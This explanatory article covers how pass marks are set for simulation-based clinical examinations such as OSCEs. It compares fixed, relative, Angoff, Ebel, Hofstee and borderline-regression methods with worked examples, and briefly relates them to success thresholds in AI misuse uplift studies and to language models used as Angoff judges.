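# Setting pass marks for simulation-based examinations, and success thresholds for simulated misuse tasks

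## What is a pass mark, and what has to be decided in setting one?

A pass mark is the lowest score that passes an examination. Medical schools and licensing bodies need one for every pass-or-fail test, including tests in which the candidate treats an actor or a manikin instead of a real patient. Standard setting is the documented procedure by which qualified people choose that score. The many methods for doing this can give different pass marks for the same examination. *Overcome the 60% passing score and improve the quality of assessment* (Tekian and Norcini, 2015) states that there is no "gold standard" among them.

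### One station, two kinds of score

A common format for such tests is the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE). Candidates rotate through a series of stations, and an examiner scores a short simulated clinical task at each. According to Abed and Elaraby's *Measuring the Effect of Using a Borderline Students’ Characteristics Model on Reliability* (2022), the first OSCE was held in 1975 and had 18 stations and two rest stations. The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges' *Guidance for standard setting* (2015), written for British postgraduate examinations, describes 15 to 25 stations of five to ten minutes each as typical.

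The University of Edinburgh's *OSCE Station Instructions* (2024) includes a complete example. The candidate has five minutes with Mr Jones, a 75-year-old man who has had repeated unexplained falls. Mr Jones is played by a simulated patient, a person trained for the part, who lets his left foot drop as he walks. The candidate explains a walking test, then watches him get up from a chair, walk to the wall, turn, come back and sit down. Finally, the candidate reports the findings to the examiner. If the candidate does not stay close, Mr Jones becomes unsteady, as if he might fall backwards.

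The examiner scores all this on a checklist. Candidates earn two marks for introducing themselves, two for explaining the purpose of the test and up to four for explaining its stages. Conducting the test safely earns up to eight marks, and a full report, including the dropped foot, earns ten. The examiner can add up to ten bonus marks for qualities such as rapport and organisation, and Mr Jones gives up to four for the explanation he received. The checklist score is the candidate's share of the maximum 40 marks. On a checklist whose items all count the same, it is the share of listed actions the candidate performed correctly. The examiner also gives a global rating, which is an overall judgement of the performance on a six-step scale, regardless of the total.

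A candidate's checklist score and global rating can disagree. A candidate who takes no precautions against a fall gets two of the eight safety marks, but with full marks everywhere else would still score 34 out of 40, or 85 per cent. An examiner who had just seen an elderly man nearly fall might well fail the same performance. Abed and Elaraby measured how closely the two scores followed each other at 20 stations. The squared correlation, which is 1 when the scores follow each other perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, ranged from 0.01 to 0.96. Only about 20 students took each station, so some of that spread is chance.

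A simulator replaces the patient when a task would be dangerous or unpleasant for a volunteer. *Analysis of OSCE-based clinical competency assessment among critical care medicine residents* describes a final examination in Zhejiang, China, in which trainees work on simulated patients or medical simulators. The tasks include resuscitation and passing a breathing tube into the windpipe.

### The trouble with a fixed percentage

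The simplest way to set a pass mark is to choose a fixed percentage. The Zhejiang health authorities require 80 out of 100 at each of the seven stations, whether the task is taking a history or putting in a breathing tube. Tekian and Norcini report that institutions around the world commonly apply one figure, such as 60 per cent, to all their examinations.

In an invented example, a school sets the pass mark at 70 per cent for two stations, each with a 20-item checklist. A candidate who is only just competent gets 17 items right when taking a blood pressure at one station, and 11 when treating a manikin that represents a collapsed patient at the other. The pass mark is 14 items at both stations, so candidates who get 14 to 16 at the blood-pressure station pass although they are not competent, and candidates who get 11 to 13 at the manikin station fail although they are.

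If the school adds the two scores together, the errors happen to cancel for the just-competent candidate, who scores 17 plus 11, or 28 out of 40, which is 70 per cent. This cancellation depends on the mix of tasks. If both stations were as hard as the manikin station, the same candidate would score 22 and fail by six items.

*Standard setting*, a comparison of two methods, cites the measurement theorist Michael Kane's distinction between a standard and a passing score. The standard is a conceptual boundary between acceptable and unacceptable performance, while the passing score is a point on the scale of marks. In the invented example, the standard stayed the same while the corresponding score fell from 17 to 11. Bandaranayake (2008), in *Setting and maintaining standards in multiple choice examinations*, concludes that a constant pass mark cannot be justified, since examinations vary in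 difficulty.

A school could defend its 70 per cent by writing every station so that a just-competent candidate scores about 70. Someone would then have to judge each task's difficulty in advance, and Tekian and Norcini object that examiners end up choosing content to suit the figure. Zhejiang's centrally calibrated scoring rubrics and trained examiners make the marking more consistent, but inserting a breathing tube is still harder than taking a history. Where university rules require a fixed pass mark, Tekian and Norcini suggest rescaling. If the required mark is 60 per cent and a standard-setting panel sets 54, the school converts 54 to 60 and adjusts everyone's scores to match.

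The General Medical Council (GMC), the British regulator of doctors, no longer uses a fixed pass mark in PLAB 2, its OSCE for doctors who qualified abroad. According to the GMC's *Understanding your results*, the pass mark varies with the difficulty of the stations, and candidates who sit PLAB 2 on the same day at different centres have different pass marks. Examiners do not know the pass mark while scoring because the GMC calculates it afterwards.

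### Relative and absolute standards

A relative (or norm-referenced) standard passes or fails candidates according to how they perform compared with the others. The University of Aberdeen gives the example of failing the lowest 10 per cent of a year group. Another version sets the pass mark two standard deviations below the average score. These rules partly adjust for hard stations, because a difficult task lowers everyone's score and the pass mark with it. But the pass mark also falls when the candidates are weaker. In a year of 100 candidates, the 10 per cent rule fails ten people even if all 100 are competent, and if 30 are not competent, it passes at least 20 of them.

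For this reason *Implementing statistical equating for MRCP(UK) parts 1 and 2*, a paper on an examination for British physicians, calls relative standards generally unacceptable in high-stakes examinations. The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges reserves them for special circumstances, such as when there are a limited number of posts to fill.

An absolute (or criterion-referenced) standard is a level of competence, and the pass mark is the score that corresponds to it. In principle, every candidate could pass, or none could. The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges accepts that a properly run procedure may occasionally produce a pass rate of zero.

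Absolute standards still depend partly on comparison between people. In *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, written for the American testing organisation ETS, Zieky and Perie observe that ideas about what a person should be able to do depend on what people can do. For example, nobody would require a three-minute mile for proficiency in physical education.

### Judging the tasks or judging the candidates

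In a test-centred method, judges examine the tasks and estimate how a borderline candidate would do on each checklist item, as in the Angoff method. In an examinee-centred method, judges consider real candidates or performances, typically by giving global ratings. The pass mark comes from the checklist scores of those candidates, as in the borderline-group and contrasting-groups methods.

A panel can make test-centred judgements before anyone has sat the examination. But it is judging an imaginary performance, and Zieky and Perie think that such judgements need to be checked against the scores of real test takers. If the check goes badly, they think the organisers should be prepared to choose the pass mark another way. An OSCE examiner sees the actual performance, but examinee-centred methods can have a different difficulty. *The objective structured clinical examination in family medicine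 training*, a review for South Africa, notes that one such method, borderline regression, needs a large number of candidates to be statistically reliable.

Most methods of either kind depend on the borderline candidate, a real or imagined person whose competence is just at the line between pass and fail. Zieky and Perie look for this person where the best performer who still deserves to fail meets the worst performer who still deserves to pass. For Tekian and Norcini it is someone with an even chance of passing, who would succeed on one day and fail on another. Their description may include "forgivable" gaps that later training will fill. (The Academy's glossary also uses the phrase for anyone whose score lands close to the pass mark. That is a different matter, since such a person may be clearly competent and have had a bad day.)

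Examiners find it hard to picture a borderline candidate. Abed and Elaraby briefed one group of examiners on how borderline students typically take histories, examine patients and communicate, and did not brief a second group. The groups then examined on parallel OSCE circuits. Their pass marks were almost the same, at 68 and 68.8 per cent. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently the stations rank the same candidates, was 0.86 with the briefing and 0.57 without it. The 41 students were split between the circuits, so differences between the students or the examiners could also explain the gap in alpha.

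### Combining the parts

An examination with several parts needs a rule for combining the results. Under a compensatory rule, only the total score counts, so strong parts can offset weak ones. Under a conjunctive rule, the candidate must pass each specified part. Zieky and Perie imagine a student who scores 36 in algebra, where the pass mark is 30, and 20 in geometry, where it is 26. The student passes under a compensatory rule, because the total of 56 equals the sum of the two pass marks, but fails under a conjunctive rule because of the geometry score.

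Conjunctive rules make sense for failings that nothing else can make up for, such as leaving Mr Jones to walk unattended. They can apply within a single station. *Use of Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)* describes a Nigerian course in fitting hormonal contraceptive devices, where the organisers divided a 62-item checklist into critical and non-critical steps. To pass, trainees had to get every critical step and 80 per cent of the non-critical steps right.

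The argument against conjunctive rules is that they can fail competent candidates by chance. An examiner sees a candidate for only a few minutes at each station, so luck affects a single station's score more than it affects the total. If results are independent, a competent candidate with a 95 per cent chance of passing each station has only a 36 per cent chance of passing all 20. The Academy reports that assessment specialists therefore tend to favour fully compensatory rules, while examiners tend to prefer a mixture.

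To pass PLAB 2, candidates must reach the overall pass mark and also pass a minimum number of stations. Such a minimum can itself become an arbitrary fixed number. *Setting defensible minimum stations passed standards in OSCE type assessments* proposes a way to derive the minimum and argues that in many settings this is more defensible than choosing a number in advance.

### False passes and false fails

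Any pass mark will misclassify some candidates, either by passing someone who is not competent (a false pass) or by failing someone who is (a false fail). These errors may occur because the pass mark is in the wrong place or because the candidate's score on the day is a poor guide to their competence. Raising the pass mark reduces false passes but increases false fails.

How to balance false passes against false fails depends on which does more harm. Zieky and Perie think a false pass is clearly worse when the candidates are airline pilots. For most school examinations, reasonable people disagree about which error is worse, and Zieky and Perie treat this as a disagreement about values, which evidence cannot settle. They add that if either error did no harm, there would be no need for a pass mark. If passing incompetent candidates were harmless, for example, the best policy would be to pass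 everybody.

The GMC raises the pass mark for PLAB 2 so that fewer incompetent candidates pass, even though more competent ones near the line then have to try again. It adds up the pass marks of the stations and then adds one standard error of measurement, roughly the typical distance between a candidate's actual score and the score they would get on a test free of error. If those errors follow a bell curve, a candidate whose error-free score is exactly the unadjusted mark would reach that mark half the time, but would reach the raised mark about 16 per cent of the time.

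### From a judgement to a number

Zieky and Perie say there is no "true" pass mark that a perfect panel using a perfect method would discover. Equally able and well-trained panels will choose different pass marks because their members hold different opinions. A fixed pass mark of 70 per cent is also an opinion, formed without looking at the tasks or the candidates. It is therefore useful to know who judged, what they looked at and how the organisers combined their judgements.

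The judges need to know the subject and the kind of candidate who sits the examination. For test-centred methods, the Academy finds a consensus around 10 to 15 judges. Tekian and Norcini note that judges' ability to answer the questions themselves may shift the pass mark. The data judges see also matters, and organisers commonly collect a first round of judgements without any, then show the panel how candidates performed and ask again.

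A panel can combine its judgements by simply averaging them, but one very severe judge can raise the average. The Academy wants organisers to decide beforehand how they will treat such outliers, so that nobody is tempted to steer the result. The people with authority over the examination may still change the panel's figure before adopting it.

Researchers who test whether AI helps people to do harm face the same decision. An uplift study measures how much better people do a misuse-related task with AI assistance than without it. This difference is called uplift, although *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that leading AI organisations define the word in contradictory ways. Testing the harmful task directly would be unethical and unsafe (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, 2026), so participants work on a proxy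 task, a harmless task chosen to need the same skills. The success threshold is the score or measurement at which one attempt counts as successful. The action threshold is the amount of uplift or capability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. In biology, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers typically set the action threshold where a model could significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat.

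## How does the Angoff method set a pass mark from the tasks?

In the Angoff method, judges estimate how likely a borderline candidate is to succeed on each item. The sum of a judge's estimates is the score that judge expects from a borderline candidate, and the average of these scores across all judges is the pass mark. The method is named after William Angoff, a researcher at ETS, who described it in a 1971 handbook chapter. ETS reissued the chapter as a book, *Scales, Norms, and Equivalent Scores*, in 1984.

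Angoff described two methods in no more than nine sentences, by Chapman's (2014) count in *Angovian Methods for Standard Setting in Medical Education*. In the main text, a judge pictures a "minimally acceptable person" and decides whether that person could answer each item. Every yes adds one point to the pass mark. In a footnote, Angoff suggested that the judge could instead state the probability of a correct answer. According to Ricker (2006), in *Setting Cut-Scores*, the footnote's method became one of the most common in use, and many people mistake it for the original proposal. Angoff credited it to Ledyard Tucker.

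The wording of the question can change a judge's estimate. A judge may think that a just-competent candidate should always check whether a collapsed patient is breathing, but that one in five would forget. Asking what candidates *should* do then gives an estimate of 1.0, while asking what they *would* do gives 0.8. Chapman recounts that Michael Zieky asked Angoff in the early 1980s whether he had meant "could" or "would", and that Angoff did not think it mattered very much. Burr, Zahra and colleagues (2017) found in *Angoff anchor statements* that the wording still varies in practice.

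### The modified procedure

Most organisers now add training, discussion or performance data to Angoff's outline and call the result a modified Angoff method. They begin by choosing judges and agreeing on a description of the borderline candidate. *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* (Kassab, Shadan and colleagues, 2026) describes a science examination at Dubai Medical University, for which the judges were ten members of staff who had taught the curriculum for at least two years. The judges had two hours of training and practised on five questions from outside the examination. Their borderline student studied for an average amount of time, knew enough for a borderline pass and struggled to score above the threshold. This description is partly circular, because the judges were there to set the threshold. A list of what the student can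 and cannot yet do would have guided them better.

Each judge then estimates, for every item, the probability that a borderline candidate would get it right. Zieky and Perie suggest that judges who are uncomfortable with probabilities imagine 100 borderline candidates and say how many would get the item right. On a multiple-choice question with four options, the estimate should usually be at least 25 per cent, since a candidate who knows nothing can still guess.

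After the first few items, the judges compare their estimates. Zieky and Perie advise moving on if the estimates are within about ten percentage points of each other. Otherwise, a judge with one of the highest estimates and a judge with one of the lowest explain their reasons. Anyone may then change their estimate, but the judges don't have to agree.

The organisers may then show the panel what share of actual candidates got each item right, and how many would fail at the provisional pass mark. The judges cannot just copy these shares, because the average candidate is rarely borderline. They make a second set of estimates, which the organisers average. To limit the effect of outliers, some organisers use the median instead, or drop the judges with the highest and lowest estimates before averaging.

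Another choice is whether to give the judges the correct answers. Judges who have the answers can think an item is easier than it is, which pushes the pass mark up. Without the answers, they may feel that they are being tested themselves. Zieky and Perie's solution is to have the judges take the test before giving them the answers. An OSCE checklist makes this harder, because each item already describes the correct action.

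### A worked example

If there are J judges, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that judge j gives for item i, the formula is:

pass mark = (1/J) × Σⱼ Σᵢ pᵢⱼ

The inner sum adds one judge's estimates over all the items. The outer sum adds the judges' totals, and dividing by J gives the average total. In an invented example, three judges rate a five-item checklist for treating a collapsed patient.

| Checklist item | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
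|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks whether the patient responds | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.87 |
| Calls for help | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| Opens the airway and checks breathing | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| Places hands correctly for chest compressions | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| Keeps to the right depth and rate | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| **Total** | **3.2** | **3.5** | **3.8** | **3.50** |

The pass mark is 3.5 out of 5, or 70 per cent. If candidates can score only whole items, they need four to pass. This rounding matters much less on a long checklist.

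The judges' totals have a standard deviation of 0.3 items, or 6 percentage points. Dividing 6 by the square root of three, the number of judges, gives a standard error of about 3.5 points. This estimates how far the pass mark would typically move if the organisers repeated the exercise with other, similar judges. With only three judges, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, running from about 55 to 85 per cent. With 12 judges who differed as much, the standard error would be 1.7 points.

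Ricker gives the standard deviation as the standard error, which would be 6 points here. This measures how far a single judge typically is from the average, so it does not fall as the panel grows. Ricker also reports MacCann and Stanley's objection that the usual standard error assumes independent judgements. Discussion tends to bring judges' totals closer together, which shrinks the calculated error even though another panel might have reached a different pass mark.

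### Simpler questions and Ebel's method

Many judges find probabilities difficult, so some organisers have gone back to Angoff's original yes-or-no question. Ricker describes two comparisons of the methods. Impara and Plake found in 1997 that both gave essentially the same pass mark, although their judges had used percentages immediately before answering yes or no. In 2002, Chinn and Hertz had separate groups of judges use the two methods. Judges found the yes-or-no question easier, but the pass marks it produced changed more between rounds and depended more on the performance data the judges saw.

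A yes-or-no answer also discards information. If the judges in the example said yes to every item they had rated above 0.5, their totals would be 4, 4 and 5, and the pass mark would rise from 70 to 87 per cent. This rounding makes the pass mark too high when a checklist mostly lists actions that a borderline candidate probably performs, though the errors would largely cancel out on a test with as many hard items as easy ones.

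The three-level Angoff method adds "maybe", which counts as half a point. If "maybe" covered estimates from 0.4 to 0.6, the three totals would be 3.5, 4 and 4.5, for a pass mark of 80 per cent. This is still too high, but closer. For tasks that earn several marks, Hambleton and Plake's extended Angoff method has judges predict the borderline candidate's score on each aspect of a task and weight the aspects by importance. (Mastery Angoff, for training that everyone must complete, replaces the borderline candidate with a learner who is ready for the next stage.)

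Robert Ebel's method takes the importance of each item into account. Each judge sorts the items by difficulty (easy, medium or hard) and by relevance (essential, important, acceptable or questionable), which gives 12 groups. The judge then estimates what percentage of each group a borderline candidate would get right. Suppose a judge sorts a 20-item checklist into four of these groups, and expects a borderline candidate to get right 95 per cent of the eight essential and easy items, 60 per cent of the four essential and hard items, 70 per cent of the six important and medium items, and 30 per cent of the two acceptable and hard items. The judge's pass mark would be 7.6 + 2.4 + 4.2 + 0.6, or 14.8 out of 20.

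In Ebel's method, a judge makes at most 12 numerical estimates, however long the test is, but first has to classify every item by both difficulty and relevance. Classifying items as essential raises the pass mark only if judges expect borderline candidates to do better on them than on other items of similar difficulty. It does not change how many marks an item is worth.

Some critics think that difficulty should play no part. Burr, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Standard setting anchor statements*, propose that judges rate how important it is to know the material an item tests. Chapman similarly suggests interpreting Angoff so that each "must know" item adds its full marks to the pass mark and every other item adds nothing. This comes closer to stating what a competent person has to do, but it does not guarantee that candidates who pass have done those things. If the first four items in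 the example were the essential ones, the pass mark would be four out of five, and a candidate could reach it without calling for help. Preventing this requires a conjunctive rule.

### Checking the failure rate

Judges who work from the items alone may set a pass mark with unexpected consequences. Yim and Shin (2020), in *Using the Angoff method to set a standard on mock exams*, had 16 nursing professors rate two practice papers for the Korean nursing licence. The resulting pass marks were 74.4 and 76.8, compared with the traditional 60 per cent. By contrast, in *Competency-based Standard Setting for a High-stakes Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)*, new pass marks from a modified Angoff procedure substantially reduced the failure rate.

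In the Hofstee method, named after the Dutch psychologist Willem Hofstee, judges consider such consequences directly. Each judge gives the highest and lowest pass marks they would accept, and the highest and lowest failure rates. Suppose the averages are 60 and 75 per cent for the pass mark, and 5 and 25 per cent for the failure rate. On a graph with the pass mark along the bottom and the failure rate up the side, the organisers draw a straight line from the lowest pass mark and highest failure rate (60, 25) to the highest pass mark and lowest failure rate (75, 5). They also plot a curve showing the share of candidates who would fail at each possible pass mark. The Hofstee pass mark is where the curve crosses the line, which is at 66 if 17 per cent of candidates would fail at that mark.

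Organisers can also use the Hofstee limits to check an Angoff result. If the Angoff pass mark were 70 and 24 per cent of candidates failed, both figures would be within the limits and the organisers could keep the pass mark. If 40 per cent failed, they would have to find out whether the judges had expected too much or the candidates were weak. They could not tell which from the limits, because the failure rate depends on who sits the examination. Organisers who lower the pass mark whenever too many people fail are using a partly relative standard. The Hofstee method may also give no pass mark, because the curve may not cross the line.

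The equal Z-score (EZ) method draws on both Angoff and Hofstee. In *Standard setting made easy*, Shulruf, Yang and colleagues (2020) asked 31 clinicians in Taiwan for the lowest score on each OSCE station that shows without any doubt that a candidate is competent, and the highest that shows without any doubt that a candidate is incompetent. The pass mark lies between the two averages, the same number of standard errors from each. If the averages were 50 and 65, with standard errors of 2 and 3, the pass mark would be 56, three standard errors from both. It is therefore closer to the average on which the judges agree more.

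Each panel took an hour or less for 12 stations. Their average pass marks were 60.6, 59.3 and 63.3 per cent, so the choice of clinicians still made some difference. The researchers also calculated an average confidence of about 97 per cent that the pass mark was neither a clear pass nor a clear fail. This figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because confidence rises with the gap between the two averages, and a wide gap means that the clinicians were unsure about a wide range of scores. The method also does not check the failure rate, since clinicians are not asked about it.

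### How many judges?

Real examinations have no known correct pass mark to compare a panel's with, so Shulruf, Wilkinson and colleagues (2016), in *Insights into the Angoff method*, simulated judges on a computer and set the true pass mark themselves. They randomly assigned each judge's accuracy, strictness and influence over the other judges. Panels of 5 to 80 judges rated tests of 5 to 80 items. The researchers ran each of the 49 combinations 100 times, for a total of 4,900 panels.

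On tests of ten items or fewer, adding judges made the pass mark more precise until the panel reached about 30. On longer tests, precision improved little beyond 15 to 20 judges. The researchers recommend at least 15 judges for a test of 80 items or more, at least 20 for about 15 items, and about 30 for ten. They count each OSCE station as one item, so a typical OSCE would need 20 to 30 judges. The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges considers 10 to 15 usual. If judges rate every action on every checklist, there are many more items, and the recommendation for long tests may be more relevant.

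The pass mark may still be inexact even when adding judges would gain little. Shulruf and colleagues cite Richard Jaeger's calculation that a panel would need at least 87 randomly chosen judges to be 95 per cent sure that the error was no greater than one item.

Agreement among the judges was a poor guide to whether they were right. It explained only 5.1 per cent of the variation in precision, because judges can agree perfectly and all be too strict. Panels that were neither too strict nor too lenient overall came closest to the true pass mark. The researchers assumed from earlier studies that experts are stricter than others, so they recommend mixing levels of expertise.

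A second round of judgements did not reduce the average error, which was 0.060 in the first round and 0.061 in the second, on a scale where judges' strictness has a standard deviation of 1. But the simulated judges did not see performance data or hear arguments, so the second round only gave more weight to the influential ones. A real judge might point out that candidates often skip a step because the manikin makes it awkward, but the simulation did not model such discussion. The simulation also assumes that strict and lenient judges balance out across the population of judges. If clinicians in general expect too much of students, a bigger panel will still set the pass mark too high, and will do so more consistently.

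### Can judges estimate the probabilities?

In a 1993 report for the National Academy of Education, Lorrie Shepard and colleagues argued that judges cannot do the task the Angoff method requires. Ricker reports that Shepard later claimed the task exceeds human cognitive capacities. The measurement researcher Ronald Berk called picturing a group of minimally competent candidates a "nearly impossible cognitive task". Ronald Hambleton and colleagues replied to the critics in 2000, and Ricker collects some evidence for each side.

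Studies disagree on how accurately judges can estimate borderline candidates' performance. Goodwin found in 1999 that judges' estimates differed on average by only 0.03 from the actual proportions of borderline candidates who got the items right, and Plake and Impara reported similar results in 2001. Other studies found that judges had difficulty making these estimates, including an earlier one by Impara and Plake, who later attributed its poor results to a lack of training and practice. Chapman found that, in three successive years, academics at a small Australian medical school could not accurately predict how borderline students would perform.

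The average difference can be small even when the errors on single items are large, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out. Suppose the true probabilities for five items are 0.95, 0.85, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. A judge who writes 0.7 for every item gets the total exactly right, at 3.5, without noticing that some items are harder than others. The same judge would also arrive at 70 per cent for a much harder test. The main advantage of the Angoff method over a fixed percentage is that the pass mark should fall when the tasks are harder, but this happens only if the estimates at least roughly follow the difficulty of the items.

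Judges seem to vary in how well they estimate difficulty. *Implementing statistical equating for MRCP(UK) parts 1 and 2* cites studies in which judges' estimates were close to random unless they saw performance data. The Dubai judges, who knew their students' past grades but not the results for each question, did better. Kassab and colleagues found a correlation of 0.44 between the panel's average estimates and the share of students who got each question right. This is well above chance but leaves most of the variation in difficulty unexplained. Part of the mismatch may arise because the results cover all students, not just borderline ones.

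Performance data makes the estimates more realistic, but may replace the judgement it was meant to inform. The MRCP(UK) paper quotes a warning that judges may be "essentially replacing their content-based judgments with norm-referenced judgements". The organisers would then be using an elaborate procedure to set a relative standard. Ricker cites a 1988 study in which judges used the data only about a quarter of the time and usually changed their estimates by little. Zieky and Perie would still show judges the data, because they otherwise rely on their own beliefs about candidates. That seems the better choice, provided the organisers keep the first-round estimates to see how much the data changed them.

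Verheggen and colleagues concluded in 2008 that a judge's decision on an item reflects the judge's "inherent stringency" and knowledge of the subject. The pass mark therefore depends partly on who is on the panel. For example, an anaesthetist who inserts breathing tubes every day may have forgotten which steps are hard for a beginner.

Even so, separate panels can reach similar results. *Standard setting for dental knowledge tests* describes a study of nine American examinations for teachers, in which pairs of panels with 14 to 23 judges each set nearly the same pass marks, with or without discussion. In the dental tests, Angoff and Ebel ratings were reproducible across groups of judges for short-answer questions but not for multiple-choice ones. The researchers suggest that judges find it hard to predict whether a borderline candidate will choose a plausible wrong option. If they are right,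 OSCE checklists may be easier to judge than multiple-choice papers, because a candidate can seldom guess the next step from a list of options. In *Refining competency benchmarks*, a review of Angoff studies in dental education, Lin, Badrul Hisham and colleagues (2026) also found strong agreement between judges, although the simulation showed that agreement is only weak evidence that a panel is right.

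### Language models as judges

Language models can rate hundreds of items without tiring, and several recent studies have used them to do so. Some of these studies collected only judgements of difficulty. *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult* (2026) had 12 models place each item on a difficulty scale from 0 to 100. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) had six models also judge which of two items would be harder for the candidates, with each item compared at least 40 times. These judgements rank items by difficulty, but setting a pass mark also requires someone to decide how far up the ranking a borderline candidate can get.

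Kassab and colleagues asked five language models, including versions of GPT, Claude and DeepSeek, for Angoff ratings of 120 multiple-choice questions. The models received the same training slides, past grades and correct answers as the ten faculty judges. Each model then estimated what percentage of borderline students would get each question right.

| | Ten faculty judges | Five language models |
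|---|---|---|
| Average pass mark | 69.13% | 68.94% |
| Range of individual judges | 59.23% to 81.21% | 66.18% to 72.15% |
| Variation in ratings due to some judges being stricter overall | 16.4% | 2.6% |
| Correlation with the share of students who got each question right | 0.44 | 0.55 |

The two pass marks differed by about 0.2 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.2 to 2.9. Before applying them, the researchers subtracted one standard error of measurement, which favours borderline candidates (the GMC adds one for PLAB 2). The same 52 of the 73 students passed with either pass mark. This is not further evidence that the two marks agree, because each question is worth 0.83 percentage points and both adjusted marks, 64.48 and 64.67 per cent, therefore require 78 correct answers.

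The models' estimates were more consistent with each other than the staff's were. They also followed the actual difficulty of the questions somewhat more closely, although the researchers did not test whether this second difference could be due to chance. The researchers warn that the models may agree because they share training data and design. Five similar models might all make the same mistake, as might a panel of colleagues who trained together. The shared grades may also have pulled both panels towards the same average. The models differed in how they approached the borderline student: DeepSeek picked out students whose grades were near the pass threshold, while MedGemma, a medical model from Google, worked mainly from the difficulty of the questions.

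Each model rated the examination only once, so the study cannot show whether a model would give the same pass mark on another day. The study would be hard to repeat exactly, because the article calls the OpenAI model GPT-5.2 in some places and GPT-5.4 in another. It also covered only one written examination, in basic science. Kassab and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to an OSCE, where a model would have to predict what a nervous student does with a patient in the room.

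## How do borderline candidates' scores set a pass mark?

After an OSCE, the organisers can find out what borderline candidates actually scored, whereas judges using the Angoff method predict those scores. The borderline-group method uses only the scores of candidates whom examiners rated as borderline, while borderline regression uses all candidates' scores.

### The borderline-group method

For each station, the organisers collect the checklist scores of everyone whose global rating was borderline. The mean or median of these scores is the station's pass mark.

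Abed and Elaraby used the mean. *Comparison of Standard Setting Procedures to Establish Defensible Passing Standards*, a 2025 study of physical therapy students, also used it. The median is safer when the group is small. If five borderline candidates score 55, 58, 60, 62 and 90, the median is 60, but the score of 90 raises the mean to 65.

When the pass mark is the borderline group's median score, about half of that group fails the station. This fits Tekian and Norcini's description of a borderline candidate as someone with an even chance of passing. It also means that the failure rate depends on how many candidates examiners rate as borderline. If they rate 60 of 100 candidates as borderline, about 30 of those will fail, along with most of the candidates they rated as fails.

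### Borderline regression

Borderline regression turns the ratings into numbers, for example 1 for fail, 2 for borderline, 3 for good and 4 for excellent. The organisers plot each candidate's checklist score against their rating and fit a straight line:

checklist score = a + b × global rating

The slope, b, is how many points the score rises with each step in the rating. The intercept, a, is the score where the line would be at a rating of zero. The pass mark is the height of the line at the borderline rating. If a = 40, b = 11 and the borderline rating is 2, the pass mark is 40 + 11 × 2, or 62.

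These invented scores for ten candidates produce exactly that line:

| Global rating | Checklist scores | Average score | Height of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fail) | 45 | 45 | 51 |
| 2 (borderline) | 64, 72 | 68 | 62 |
| 3 (good) | 68, 70, 72, 76 | 71.5 | 73 |
| 4 (excellent) | 80, 84, 88 | 84 | 84 |

The borderline-group method would set the pass mark at 68, the average of the two borderline candidates' scores. Regression sets it at 62 because the other eight candidates' scores also affect the regression line. The candidate who scored 64 passes with regression but fails with the borderline-group method.

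*Comparing the cut score for the borderline group method and borderline regression* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes a real case from *Standard Setting in a Small Scale OSCE* (Wood and colleagues). Only 12 of 59 candidates had a borderline rating, and the pass rate was 69 per cent with the borderline-group method but 92 per cent with borderline regression. Examiners could choose between two borderline ratings, and all 12 candidates received the better one, "borderline satisfactory", so their scores gave little information about candidates just below the line.

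Regression assumes that the step from fail to borderline equals the step from good to excellent, and that scores rise in a straight line with the ratings. Organisers also have to choose which point on the rating scale sets the pass mark. On a six-point scale with no single borderline rating, *Assessing the validity of an OSCE* used the midpoint, 3.5. RCEMLearning's *Standard setting in an OSCE*, a guide to British emergency medicine examinations, similarly places the pass mark midway between a borderline pass and a borderline fail.

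For PLAB 2, the GMC sets the pass mark slightly above borderline. Its scale runs from 0 to 3, with borderline at 1, and Homer (2026), in *A review of the dynamic setting of the stations-to-pass requirement*, reports that the GMC reads the pass mark at 1.2. In the invented example, moving up by the same 0.2 of a step would raise the pass mark from 62 to 64.2.

### A comparison in Korea

Park and colleagues applied both methods to an OSCE that 107 fourth-year students from five Korean medical schools took in July 2021. Seven stations used simulated patients, and the eighth used a manikin to represent a man who had collapsed in a hospital corridor. The 32 examiners, all physicians, rated each performance as fail, borderline, good or excellent. The schools normally used a relative standard, with each station's pass mark one standard deviation below the average score.

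| Station | Students rated borderline | Relative standard | Borderline group (median) | Borderline regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cough and breathlessness | 28 | 62.6 | 65.6 | 63.6 |
| 2. Swollen, bruised eye | 22 | 59.7 | 61.5 | 59.3 |
| 3. Knee pain | 31 | 52.4 | 56.1 | 58.2 |
| 4. Vaginal bleeding | 41 | 48.4 | 48.5 | 50.6 |
| 5. Seizure | 17 | 50.5 | 54.7 | 57.5 |
| 6. Dizziness | 63 | 40.4 | 51.1 | 50.9 |
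| 7. Abdominal pain | 17 | 60.9 | 63.0 | 60.6 |
| 8. Collapse (manikin) | 39 | 64.5 | 69.0 | 68.6 |

Averaged over the eight stations, the pass mark was 54.9 with the relative standard and 58.7 with each of the other methods. The article gives two P values for the difference between the borderline-group and regression marks, 0.40 in the abstract and 0.99 in the results. The nearly identical averages are more consistent with 0.99.

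A relative standard can be a problem because the pass mark drops when students do badly and their scores vary widely. At the dizziness station, where the average score was 53.8, the relative pass mark dropped to 40.4 and only 21 students failed. The borderline-group pass mark was more than ten points higher, and 48 students failed. Across the stations, between 13 and 22 students failed under the relative standard, compared with between 20 and 48 under the borderline-group method.

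Park and colleagues conclude that the relative standard does not work well at difficult stations, which is right if the examiners judged the students correctly. But the examiners rated 63 of the 107 students at the dizziness station as borderline, and a pass mark set at the median borderline score automatically fails about half of those students. The researchers assumed that years of experience had given the examiners a shared understanding of "borderline", and did not check this.

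### From stations to an examination result

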